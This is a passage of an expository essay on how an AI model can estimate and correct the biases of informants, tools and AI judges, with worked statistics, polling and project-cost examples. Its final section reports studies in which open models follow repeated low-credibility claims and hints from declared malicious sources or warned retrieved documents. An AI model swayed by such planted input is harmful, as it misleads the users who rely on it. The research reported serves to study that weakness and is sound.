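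Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws the same distinction for software testing. Tests designed to find faults are good at finding them, but they do not show how often failures occur in ordinary use. One remedy is to check suspicious cases more often and then reweight the results to match the full set. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of software that matches patients to clinical trials, describes an audit in which a clinician reviewed a sample drawn about equally from four groups of cases. One group made up 82.1% of the full set and another only 4.0%, so each case from the largest group received a weight of about 3.3 and each from the smallest about 0.16. Reweighting works only if every group has some chance of being sampled, so the assistant also has to check a few reports that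 look fine.

An informant's bias can also differ by subject. If the user underestimates written reports by six days and gets bug fixes right, the average error over four tasks of each kind is −3 days, which is wrong for both. Estimating the bias separately for each subject solves this but leaves fewer cases for each estimate. A reasonable compromise is to shrink each subject's estimate towards the user's overall average. The same problem affects tools. A tool that fails on 2% of simple queries and 20% of complex ones will fail 3.8% of the time for somebody whose queries are 90% simple, and 18.2% of the time for somebody whose queries are 90% complex.

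Finally, biases can change over time. People learn from their mistakes or change jobs, and a software provider can replace the model behind a tool overnight. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested how far harmless filler text swayed automated judges. On the study's measure, the bias was 0.547 for a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for a stronger one from MiniMax. An assistant that kept using the old figure after such an upgrade would overcorrect.

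Giving recent cases more weight helps when the bias drifts, but it discards some of the evidence. If every case counts 10% less than the one after it, even an endless record provides no more information than 19 equally weighted cases, too few to detect the one-day bias reliably. If a tool has version numbers, it may be better to start a new record with each version and use the old estimate as the prior.

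### Developers' reports of their own speed

Software developers' reports of how much AI helps them show several of these problems together. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. They forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI.

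The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, but the developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. A good record of forecasting task times would therefore have been a poor reason to trust their estimates of AI's effect. Experience did not correct them, perhaps because each developer did each task only once and could not compare how long it took with and without AI.

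The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because 30–50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial's record therefore lacks many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. In a reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which fits that explanation.

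Self-reports have meanwhile become more enthusiastic. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the question. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value, and METR tentatively suspects they adjusted their answers because they knew about the 2025 result. An assistant that applied the 2025 gap of about 40 percentage points to everyone would be relying on a measurement made with older tools, and it would lower the estimates of some people who had already lowered their own.

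### Estimating error rates without the answers

For many reports nobody ever looks up the truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each informant's error rates even so, provided that several informants report on the same cases. Their application was patient records. The method starts from a rough guess at the truth, such as the majority vote, and alternates two steps:

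1. Using the current error model of each informant, calculate how probable each possible truth is in each case.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractions of a case, and use them to rebuild every informant's table of reports against truths.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Suppose the current tables imply that tool A is right 90% of the time, B 80% and C 60%, and that a claim is as likely to be true as false. If A reports that the claim is true and the other two report that it is false, the first step gives it a 60% chance of being true, so A's report outweighs the other two. The second step counts the case in each tool's table as 0.6 of a true claim and 0.4 of a false one.

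It may seem odd that reports alone can show who is reliable, but the rates of agreement contain the information. If each tool is equally accurate on true and false claims and they err independently, A and B will agree in 74% of cases, A and C in 58%, and B and C in 56%. Write c for twice a tool's accuracy minus one, and s for twice a pair's agreement rate minus one. For each pair, s is then the product of the two tools' values of c, which gives

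c² for A = (s for A and B) × (s for A and C) / (s for B and C) = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

So c is 0.8, and A's accuracy is 90%. Two tools would not be enough, because they would give only one agreement rate from which to estimate two accuracies. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) likewise finds that three informative sources are enough under its assumptions. One assumption is that the analyst knows whether the sources tend to be right or wrong. Without that knowledge, c could equally be −0.8, because three tools that are usually wrong can agree with each other exactly as often as three that are usually right.

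The method can work well in practice. *BayesPath* (2026) applied a version of it to an AI model that identifies tissue from microscope slides. It found the model's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle, without using the correct labels. It had some help from a separate first guess about each slide.

### Biases that all informants share

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that informants' errors are independent of one another, given the truth. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplified version of reality that has proved very useful. The assumption fails when informants share a bias, and this failure can't be detected from how much they agree.

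In the numerical model, the reports determine only the differences between informants' biases. Adding three days to every informant's bias and subtracting three days from every true duration leaves each report unchanged, because a report is the sum of the true duration, the bias and noise. If one colleague's estimates are on average two days shorter than another's, the first colleague's may be two days too short and the second's accurate, or they may be five and three days too short.

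A prior centred on zero will still produce an estimate of each colleague's bias, and that estimate may look precise. But the part of it that represents their shared bias comes entirely from the prior.

Shared errors are common among AI models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as the truth. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges they are worth is

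k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

which comes to 2.18 for these nine. When all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. About half of these joint errors were wrong answers of "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of items, so the models shared a bias with a clear direction.

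Kohli found that, even with access to the right answers, Dawid and Skene's method and a vote weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve.

These models are old, but better ones do not seem to err more independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models made the evidence more independent and the majority vote slightly more accurate. On one of the two datasets, however, GPT, Claude and Grok did better still on their own.

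Some newer methods try to model the bias that judges share. *CARE* (2026) assumes that hidden factors, such as a liking for long or formal answers, sway all the judges together. *JABER* (2026) considers two explanations for agreement, that the label is right and that the judges share a lasting bias. It updates both as new judgements arrive. Such methods have to assume something about what a shared bias looks like, and the reports alone cannot confirm that assumption.

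### Checking a few cases

Looking up the truth in a handful of cases removes the ambiguity. Suppose three colleagues have estimated a hundred tasks, and the assistant finds the true duration of five of them, chosen at random, which gives fifteen errors. If the noise is independent and has a variance of 4, the average error has a variance of 4 / 15, which is enough to estimate the colleagues' average bias to within about a day. If all three tend to miss the same hidden problems, the noise is not independent and the margin could be closer to two days. The other 95 tasks help to show how the three colleagues differ from one another.

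Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the mistakes that judges share. Their procedure used 100 labelled examples to choose a voting rule for new data. On eight outside sets of factual claims, it chose a simple majority vote every time. Checked cases can therefore give reason to trust a consensus less, even if they don't lead to a better way of reaching one.

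The other reports can only partly reduce the need for checking. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when an automated judge is no more capable than the model it assesses, no method of removing the judge's bias can cut the number of verified answers needed by more than half.

An assistant can do some checks with little effort by comparing an informant's claims with what the assistant already knows. Hu and Ho model this in *Common Sense Reasoning about Source Credibility* with a listener who knows about broccoli but not about avocados. A source rates how healthy both are. From the broccoli rating, the listener infers whether the source is knowledgeable, whether it wants to inform, and whether it is promoting or disparaging the food.

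In Hu and Ho's simulations, how credible a listener found a source depended on the listener's own experience. A listener who had only good experiences of broccoli found a source more credible when it gave broccoli the highest rating, while one with mixed experiences preferred sources that gave middling ratings. Listeners can therefore use familiar topics to check a source only if they are right about those topics.

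The model also treats bias as specific to one topic, while a source's knowledge and helpfulness carry over between topics. Someone who sells avocados, for example, may be fair about broccoli. To measure a source's bias about avocados, the assistant therefore needs checked reports about them.

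## When to discount a report and when to correct it

From eight past tasks, the assistant estimates the user's bias at −2.67 days, with a variance of 0.44. Suppose it also has its own estimate of 14 days for the new task, based on the average time similar tasks took other people. This kind of estimate has no bias but has an error variance of 9. The assistant now has to combine its estimate with the user's estimate of 10 days.

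### Four answers to the ten-day task

Suppose the user's true bias is three days, her noise has a variance of 4, and her errors are unrelated to the errors in the assistant's own estimate. Taking her ten days at face value then has an expected squared error of 9 + 4 = 13. The assistant would do better to ignore her estimate and plan for 14 days, which has an expected squared error of 9.

If the assistant discounts her estimate, it averages the two figures and gives hers a weight w:

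expected squared error = w² × (bias² + noise variance) + (1 − w)² × variance of the assistant's own estimate

The error is smallest when w is 9 / (9 + 13), or 0.41. The plan is then 12.4 days, with an expected squared error of 5.3.

If the assistant corrects her estimate, it first replaces ten days with 12.67. This figure has a variance of 4.44, which is her noise (4) plus the remaining uncertainty about her bias (0.44). The assistant's own estimate is less precise, with a variance of 9, so the corrected figure gets a weight of 9 / (9 + 4.44), or 0.67. The assistant then plans for 13.1 days, and the expected squared error falls to 3.0.

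| Treatment of her report | Planned duration | Expected squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value | 10 days | 13 | 3.6 days |
| Ignore | 14 days | 9 | 3.0 days |
| Discount | 12.4 days | 5.3 | 2.3 days |
| Correct | 13.1 days | 3.0 | 1.7 days |

Even if the assistant knew her bias exactly, the error would still be 2.8, so a record of eight tasks already gives nearly all of the possible gain.

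Discounting does worse because it treats her bias as noise. An unbiased user with a noise variance of 13 would get the same weight of 0.41. But this user's errors mostly fall on one side, so the discounted plan is still 1.2 days too short on average.

Discounting can even move the plan in the wrong direction. Suppose the assistant's own estimate had been 11 days. Discounting her estimate of 10 days would lower the plan to 10.6 days, whereas correcting it would raise the plan to 12.1. Because she usually underestimates by 3 days, her estimate is evidence for more than 11 days, but a weighted average of 10 and 11 can't be higher than 11.

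Discounting is the better method when the assistant knows that a source is often wrong but not in which direction. If a website's figures tend to be off by about three days and are as likely to be too high as too low, the expected correction is zero, so the assistant can only give the site less weight. Discounting also suits most new informants until the assistant has checked some of their reports or knows how similar informants err.

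### A scanner that favours "safe"

With yes-or-no reports, correcting means giving each possible answer its own likelihood ratio.

Suppose a security scanner checks files before the assistant opens them. It labels 98% of safe files "safe", but it also gives that label to 60% of unsafe files. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe files, the results would be:

| | Labelled "safe" | Labelled "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
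| Safe files | 98 | 2 |
| Unsafe files | 60 | 40 |

Of the 158 files labelled "safe", 98 (62%) are safe, and of the 42 labelled "unsafe", 40 (95%) are unsafe. The assistant started with even odds, so it learns little from a "safe" label but can be nearly certain after an "unsafe" one.

The scanner is right about 138 of the 200 files, an accuracy of 69%. An assistant that stored only this score would be 69% confident in either label. It would trust "safe" a little too much and "unsafe" far too little, because the score implies a likelihood ratio of 2.2 for each label, while the true ratios are 1.6 for "safe" and 20 for "unsafe".

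The accuracy score also changes with the mix of files. If 95% of the files are safe, the same scanner is right 95% of the time, because few of the files are the kind it tends to get wrong. The two likelihood ratios stay the same, but an "unsafe" label now raises the probability that the file is unsafe from 5% to only 51%.

Haenni and Hartmann (2005), in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, give a formula for combining several independent sources of this kind. If h is the prior probability that the file is safe, and n scanners label it "safe" while m label it "unsafe", then

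probability that the file is safe = h / (h + (1 − h) × (0.60 / 0.98)ⁿ × (0.40 / 0.02)ᵐ)

If the file is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, two "safe" labels and one "unsafe" label leave only a 12% chance that it is safe, although a majority vote would pass it. It would take seven "safe" labels to outweigh one "unsafe" label.

Some sources are conclusive in one direction. Haenni and Hartmann's example is a randomised test for prime numbers, which cryptographic software uses. A prime number always passes, so one failure proves that a number is not prime. A number that is not prime fails most rounds but can pass one by luck, with a probability of up to a quarter in the Miller–Rabin test, so one pass is only moderate evidence that a number is prime. Repeated passes can be strong evidence because each round uses a new random choice. The chance of a non-prime passing ten rounds is below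 one in a million. Running the same file scanner ten times would not strengthen the evidence in this way.

The scanner's "unsafe" verdict, like an agent's admission of failure, deserves extra weight because it goes against the source's bias. The same usually holds for a vendor's admission that a rival product is faster. But even a small rise in the error rate can greatly reduce that weight. If the scanner wrongly flags 4% of safe files instead of 2%, the ratio for "unsafe" drops from 20 to 10. A seller can also concede a small flaw in order to seem honest, and the concession is then little evidence of anything beyond that flaw.

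The user's time estimates have no such asymmetry. If she underestimates by three days on average whatever the task, the assistant should add three days to an estimate of twenty just as it would to an estimate of five, and give both the same weight.

### Anti-experts

The scanner's "safe" label is evidence that a file is safe, even though most unsafe files also get it, because safe files get it even more often. Reading "safe" as "unsafe" would therefore be a mistake. A source is an anti-expert on a yes-or-no question only if its answer has a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning that it gives the answer more often when the answer is false than when it is true.

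Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, distinguish an unreliable faculty, which tracks the truth poorly, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to get things wrong. They argue that discovering one calls for a very different response from discovering the other, and the same holds for informants. The assistant should give an unreliable informant little or no weight, but it can learn from an anti-reliable one by inverting what they report.

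Piovarchy (2023) argues in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Ignore Unwelcome Epistemic Company* that true anti-experts are rare. Being wrong about every coin toss is as hard as being right about every one, since both require information about the coin. People overestimate how common anti-experts are because they have met many people who know nothing. Someone who knows nothing will score close to 0% on open questions, such as who the president is, but about 50% on true-or-false questions, where inverting their answers would not improve the score.

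The number of possible answers matters too. A person who predicts the roll of a die and is wrong five times out of six is guessing, but one who is wrong only four times out of six is a valuable adviser. Inverting an anti-expert's prediction of "three" gives only "not three". Even if three is certain not to come up, the probability of each other number rises only from one sixth to one fifth. An assistant that asks an agent which of six components caused a crash should therefore not dismiss the agent because it is usually wrong, or expect much from inverting its answer.

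Piovarchy adds that the result of inverting an answer can depend on how the question is worded. Suppose a commentator with a terrible record expects prices to rise. The commentator will say no when asked whether prices will stay the same, and no when asked whether they will fall. Inverting both answers implies that prices will stay the same and that they will fall, which can't both be true.

Piovarchy thinks that anti-experts, where they exist, usually depend on a reliable source. In one example, a university security guard attends scientists' talks and believes the opposite of whatever they say, because he thinks they belong to a conspiracy. Someone who cannot attend the talks could learn a good deal by believing the opposite of what the guard believes. Such cases may be more common in software than among people. If a developer accidentally swaps an accurate classifier's two output labels,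 the classifier becomes a reliable anti-expert. The right response is to fix the labels, but inverting the classifier's output works until then.

A poor score alone is weak grounds for inverting an informant's answers. Suppose one informant in a hundred is an anti-expert who is right 25% of the time, and the other 99 guess. If an informant gets 5 out of 20 yes-or-no questions right, they are still probably guessing, even though a guesser would do that badly or worse only about 2% of the time. A score of exactly 5 is about 14 times as likely from an anti-expert as from a guesser, which raises the probability that this informant is an anti-expert from 1% to 12%. Inverting their next answer would then be right about 53% of the time. Inverting becomes worthwhile with a longer record that is similarly poor, or a known cause such as swapped labels.

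An assistant may also wonder whether it is an anti-expert itself. Egan and Elga argue that believing this is never rational. If the assistant gives a claim an 80% chance of being true, it must give its belief in that claim a 20% chance of being mistaken, so it cannot also think the belief is probably wrong. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, replies that real people can become more rational by regarding themselves as anti-experts. An assistant can avoid the inconsistency by treating its first guess as one more informant's report. If its first guesses about durations have been too short, it can lengthen the next one before it forms a belief.

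### When correction does harm

The assistant's estimate of a bias contains some luck, and correcting a report passes that luck on. If the assistant subtracts the average error of n past cases without any shrinkage, the expected squared error of the corrected report is

noise variance + noise variance / n

At face value, the report has an expected squared error of bias² + noise variance. Correction therefore helps only if

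noise variance / n < bias²

In other words, the bias has to be larger than the typical error in estimating it. With the user's noise variance of 4, this gives the following minimum records, shown next to the number of tasks that a significance test needs to detect the same bias reliably:

| True bias | Tasks before plain correction helps | Tasks to detect the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 17 | 126 |
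| One day | 5 | 31 |
| Two days | 2 | 8 |
| Three days | 1 | 4 |

Even plain correction starts to help long before the bias is statistically significant, but a long record can still be too short if the source is slightly biased and very noisy. If the true bias of the automated quality scores in *MedSkillAudit* is about the 1.4 points measured over 75 cases, noise variance / n is 2.9, which is larger than the bias² of 2.0. A plain correction from such a record would make the scores less accurate on average.

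The assistant doesn't know the true bias when it applies this test. If it puts the measured bias into the formula, it will often approve a correction for a bias that was due to chance. A shrunken correction is safer. For an unbiased user with two past tasks, a plain correction adds 2.0 to the expected squared error, while the shrunken correction, with the same prior as before, adds 0.9. The shrunken correction also begins to help at a true bias of one day, compared with 1.4 days for the plain correction. Although it still increases the error for unbiased users, it helps on average across all the assistant's users if the prior describes them well.

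Even an accurate correction can go out of date. A correction helps as long as the true bias is in the same direction and more than half as large as the correction. The assistant's correction of 2.67 days still helps if the user's bias shrinks to two days, but it does harm once her bias falls below 1.33 days. If she moves to routine work that she estimates without bias, correcting her estimates raises the expected squared error from 4 to about 11. That is nearly as large as the error from believing her before, but the plan is now too long instead of too short.

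A source that already corrects itself causes the same problem. Suppose the user reads her old timesheets and starts adding two days to each estimate, which leaves a bias of one day. Her estimates now have an expected squared error of 5 if the assistant takes them at face value and 6.8 if it applies the old correction.

Besides basing its record on the estimates the user actually gave, the assistant can ask whether her ten-day estimate includes a margin for delays. If she says it does, the assistant should reduce the correction, though perhaps not to zero, because people who allow for delays may still allow too little. The thesis students did this in their worst-case forecasts.

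### Several sources with a common bias

Now suppose that several colleagues share the user's optimism and that their estimates average ten days. Each is three days too short on average, and their noise is independent. An assistant that discounts each report separately, as though the colleagues had nothing in common, gives the group more weight with every colleague who joins it. This is how the expected squared error develops:

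| Number of colleagues | Discounting each report separately | Correcting for the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 0.8 |

With discounting, more colleagues make the plan worse, because their agreement outweighs the assistant's own unbiased estimate. An assistant that knew about the shared bias could discount the group as a whole, but its error would never fall below 4.5. Correction makes the extra colleagues useful again, because it leaves only their noise, which averages out. The figures in the last column assume that the bias estimated from the user's eight tasks applies equally to all her colleagues. An error in the correction would affect every colleague's report.

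Sources can also be reliable or unreliable together without leaning in a known direction, for instance if they trained at the same school. Bovens and Hartmann model each source as either a truth-teller or a randomiser, and they extended this model to cover such cases. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) repeat one of their examples in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*. A claim has a 30% chance of being true, each source has a 50% chance of being a truth-teller, and a randomiser affirms the claim 90% of the time. After one source affirms the claim, the probability that the source is a truth-teller falls to 25%, while the probability that the claim is true rises to 48%.

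If two more independent sources affirm the claim, its probability rises to 80%, and trust in each source recovers to 42%. If instead the three sources are either all truth-tellers or all randomisers, the same reports raise the claim's probability to only 50% and trust in each source to 29%, so the second and third reports add almost nothing. The result would fall somewhere in between if a school influenced its graduates' reliability without fully determining it.

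People seem to follow this pattern roughly. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) reports two experiments with 100 participants each. Participants read that three economists, one after another, were completely certain of a stock market crash within six months. In the first experiment, participants initially put the chance of a crash at 32% on average. The first economist's prediction raised that estimate but lowered their trust in that economist. This trust rose again as the other two economists agreed.

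The participants next learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and followed the same models. Belief in the crash fell, and it fell further if the school had a bad reputation than if it had a good one. In the second experiment, where participants were not told the school's reputation, belief fell when the economists had attended the same school, but there was no such drop when they had attended different ones. A parallel story, in which biologists predicted that Norway's salmon population would grow, gave much the same results. However, when the claim was likely anyway, learning that the biologists had attended the same reputable school did not lower belief in it.

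Madsen and colleagues tested whether beliefs moved in the right direction, not whether they moved far enough. They also told participants about the shared school. An assistant usually has to find such links itself, by checking whether five web pages copy one press release or whether three agents run on the same model. If five copies of the scanner all label a file "safe", the likelihood ratio is still 1.6. Multiplying the five ratios as though the copies were independent would give about 12.

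### Polls, weather forecasts and public projects

Analysts routinely correct for known biases when they average polls. The polling site FiftyPlusOne notes that some American pollsters lean a couple of points towards one party in everything they publish, and a few by as much as six or seven points on the margin between the parties. Analysts call these leanings house effects. The site compares each pollster's surveys with the polling average for the same race, repeats this across an election cycle, and subtracts the pollster's typical difference from its results. It further adjusts polls paid for by a campaign or partisan organisation.

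In *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?*, the forecaster Nate Silver describes a similar adjustment. He combines it with weights for each poll's quality, so his average both discounts and corrects polls. He uses "bias" in the statistical sense, which may or may not reflect a pollster's politics.

Without the correction, a polling average can move even when opinion hasn't changed. Suppose one pollster always shows a party two points too far ahead and another shows it two points too far behind. If the first stops publishing for two weeks, a simple average will drop by two points. Morris (2026), in *Beware phantom poll swings (and how to spot them)*, thinks something like this explained much of a one-point decline for the Democrats in June 2026, when most new polls came from right-leaning firms. Morris publishes FiftyPlusOne's average, which already tries to adjust for this, but an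 adjustment can only partly correct the average when nearly all the recent polls lean the same way.

House effects measure how pollsters differ from one another, so adjusting for them doesn't remove an error that all pollsters share. Only an election reveals that error, and elections are rare.

Weather forecasters can correct a computer model's bias because they find out every day what the weather actually was. In 1972 Harry Glahn and Dale Lowry described a method called model output statistics, which weather services have used since the 1970s. Forecasters pair the model's past output with what a weather station then measured, and fit an equation that predicts the measurement from the output. The equation can include several variables, so if the model is two degrees too warm for a valley on clear nights but accurate on cloudy ones, the equation can lower the forecast only when the sky is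 clear.

The British government corrects the forecasts of its own officials. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), its guide to assessing public spending, requires officials to raise their estimates of cost and duration at the outset, and to lower their estimates of benefits. The size of the adjustment should come from the organisation's own average forecast errors in the past. Organisations without such a record can use generic figures, much as an assistant with no record for a user would start from the average bias of similar people. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* lists these starting adjustments:

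| Type of project | Added to duration | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 4% | 24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 39% | 51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 20% | 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 25% | 66% |
| Equipment and development, including software | 54% | 200% |

The Treasury calls these figures upper bounds, but they are the average errors that the consultancy Mott MacDonald found in past projects at the outline business case stage, and some projects overran by more. The study dates from 2002, and the Treasury still used the 66% figure in a worked example in June 2026. British project planning may have changed since 2002, and planners who know about the adjustment may already add their own margins.

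The Treasury's procedure guards against one form of double correction. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes an unusual civil engineering project that officials expect to cost £100 million. The adjustment adds £66 million. Later the officials identify a risk that would have cost £30 million and prevent it by spending £10 million. The estimate before adjustment rises to £110 million, but the adjustment falls to £36 million, for a total of £146 million. Leaving the adjustment at £66 million would still include £30 million for a risk the officials had already removed.

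*Optimism Bias* lets officials reduce the adjustment only with clear evidence that they have dealt with a cause of past overruns, and it calls for independent verification. In one example, officials expect a specialist hospital to take 28 months to build, and the full adjustment of 39% raises the forecast to 38.9 months. Because they have hired an experienced contractor, chosen a proven design and dealt with some other common causes of delay, the adjustment falls to about 30% and the forecast to 36.3 months. If the user says she has built in a margin, an assistant could likewise reduce its correction in proportion to the evidence she can provide.

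Mott MacDonald found too little data to recommend adjustments for benefits or for most operating costs. Under the guidance, officials with no other evidence should work out how far the benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile, and how likely such a fall is. An assistant without a track record to consult can do the same with the ten-day task. If the user's deadline is a month away, the plan works whether the task takes ten days or fourteen, so the assistant does not need to settle how biased she is.

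## How current language models weigh their sources

When the deadline is closer, the assistant does have to weigh the user's estimate, and how well it does this depends on its language model. Adding three days to ten is easy. It is harder to notice what is known about a source and let it affect the answer, and experiments suggest that models often fail at this. Most of these experiments use open models, which anyone can download, because the researchers need to read the exact probability of each answer or repeat a question hundreds of times. Open models are usually smaller than the ones behind popular assistants.

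### Which sources models prefer

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model saw two tables about the same invented person, building or event. The tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the two answers. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how the probability of each answer changed. Because neither the facts nor the sources were real, the models could judge only by the type of source.

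All 13 models preferred a table with any source to one marked as having no source. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also preferred newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. These preferences are a defensible starting point for an assistant that has no track record for its sources.

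However, repetition could reverse the ranking. Models tended to follow a claim from a less credible source when it appeared more than once, although repeating a claim adds no new evidence. Schuster and colleagues used further training to reduce this effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

The researchers also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named the type of source it had not favoured when choosing between tables. A developer who wants to know which sources a model trusts should therefore test how it uses their reports. The 13 models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may rank sources differently.

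### Hints from a professor, a friend and a dog

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) measured how far a single opinion moves a model's answer in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*. They gave each of three small models (Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B) 800 multiple-choice questions with four options. After each question, they added a sentence saying that a professor, "my friend" or "my dog" thought the answer was a particular option, which could be right or wrong. The models reasoned before answering, and each answered every question 200 or 500 times per condition so the researchers could estimate probabilities.

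A hint raised the log-odds of the suggested option by about the same amount on average whether the model initially gave that option a probability of 10% or 90%, as Bayes' rule predicts for a source of fixed reliability. The professor had the most influence, but the friend and the dog had nearly equal effects. In Qwen and Gemma, the dog's opinion added at least 2 to the log-odds on average, enough to raise an option from 25% to about 71%. In one case, SmolLM3's reasoning included the words "the user is probably not an expert, but their dog is".

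It is hard to say exactly how much a dog's opinion should count, so Guo and colleagues also tested sources with a stated accuracy. They told Qwen and Gemma that a predictor was right with probability r and otherwise chose one of the three wrong options at random. If the suggested option is correct, the predictor names it with probability r. If another option is correct, it names the suggested one with probability (1 − r) / 3. The log-odds should therefore change by

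log(3r / (1 − r))

The ideal response is zero for a predictor that is right 25% of the time, because such a predictor is guessing. It is −1.85 at an accuracy of 5% and 4.04 at 95%, a difference of 5.89. Over the same range, the models' actual responses differed by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer even when its stated accuracy was 25% or zero. A predictor that is right less than 25% of the time is an anti-expert, so the models should have moved away from its answers.

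The models did move away from an option when the hint itself was negative. If a professor thought the answer was *not* that option, its log-odds fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma. The models could therefore use evidence against an option, but they did not infer such evidence from a source's poor accuracy.

Describing the source as malicious did not fully remove the influence of hints either. When the hint came from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the log-odds of the suggested option still rose by about 0.44 on average, enough to raise its probability from 25% to 34%. In another test, the researchers put the hints in a retrieved document and added an explicit warning not to trust it. The warning reduced the effect by 1–2 units but left it well above zero.

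Training may be part of the cause. Guo and colleagues trained a small artificial network with two sources, one of which supplied no information, and rewarded it equally for following either. It learned to follow both, though it followed the informative source more. The experiment shows how such behaviour could arise, but not that it arose this way in Qwen or Gemma. Guo and colleagues also cite Shapira and colleagues on how training on human preferences can increase agreement with users. Repeating the main experiment on large models would have cost too much, so it is not known whether they respond to hints the same way.

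### Why one trust score is not enough

In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) ran more than ten million trials on twelve open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks included arithmetic, logic puzzles, physics and genetics. In one example, a model has to work out 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. The model assigns probabilities to possible answers before it sees the report, and Kawada and Kellis studied how the report changes them.

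Under Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the reported answer against some other answer should change by

log(r / (1 − r)) − log(e)

Here r is the probability that the source is right, and e is the share of its wrong reports that would take this value if the other answer were true. To know e, the language model needs the source's error model.

Suppose the calculator is right 90% of the time, and half of its errors are exactly ten too high. Its report of 137 then favours 137 over 127 by a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.5), or 18. If only one in a thousand of its errors is ten too high, the ratio is 9,000. A trust score based on accuracy would be the same in both cases. One score is enough only if a source spreads its errors evenly over the wrong answers. The predictor in Guo and colleagues' experiment spread its errors evenly, and with e equal to one third, the formula becomes log(3r / (1 − r)).

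Kawada and Kellis found that the models' behaviour approximately followed a different rule:

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + effect of the report

In the evidence-integration law, w measures how much of its initial preference a model keeps when it receives a report. Under Bayes' rule w is 1, because a report adds to the evidence the model already had without cancelling any of it. In the nine models that did the main arithmetic tests, w was between 0.20 and 0.65. Suppose a model initially favours 127 over 137 by 20 to 1. If w is 0.4, those odds are raised to the power 0.4, so the preference shrinks to about 3.3 to 1 before the report's own effect is added.

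The weight also depended on where the number seemed to come from. In all nine models, w was lower when the number arrived as a tool result (0.00–0.44) than when a user stated it (0.30–0.85). Models also adopted a wrong number more often when the user wrote "my calculator showed" than when the user wrote "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of about 18 percentage points, though a model can't verify either statement.

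### Errors that the model was already likely to make

To find each model's typical mistakes, Kawada and Kellis had it solve every arithmetic problem 48 times without help. They then presented its most common wrong answer to a problem as a report from a tool or user. For comparison, they also presented other wrong numbers about as far from the correct answer. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own typical mistake 65% of the time and the other wrong numbers only 6% of the time. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted their own typical mistakes 99% of the time and the other wrong numbers 63–66% of the time.

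These errors do the most damage because the model has little resistance to them. The models already assigned the typical mistake a higher probability than the right answer on 77–96% of the problems in this comparison, depending on the model, so a report that repeats the mistake looks like confirmation.

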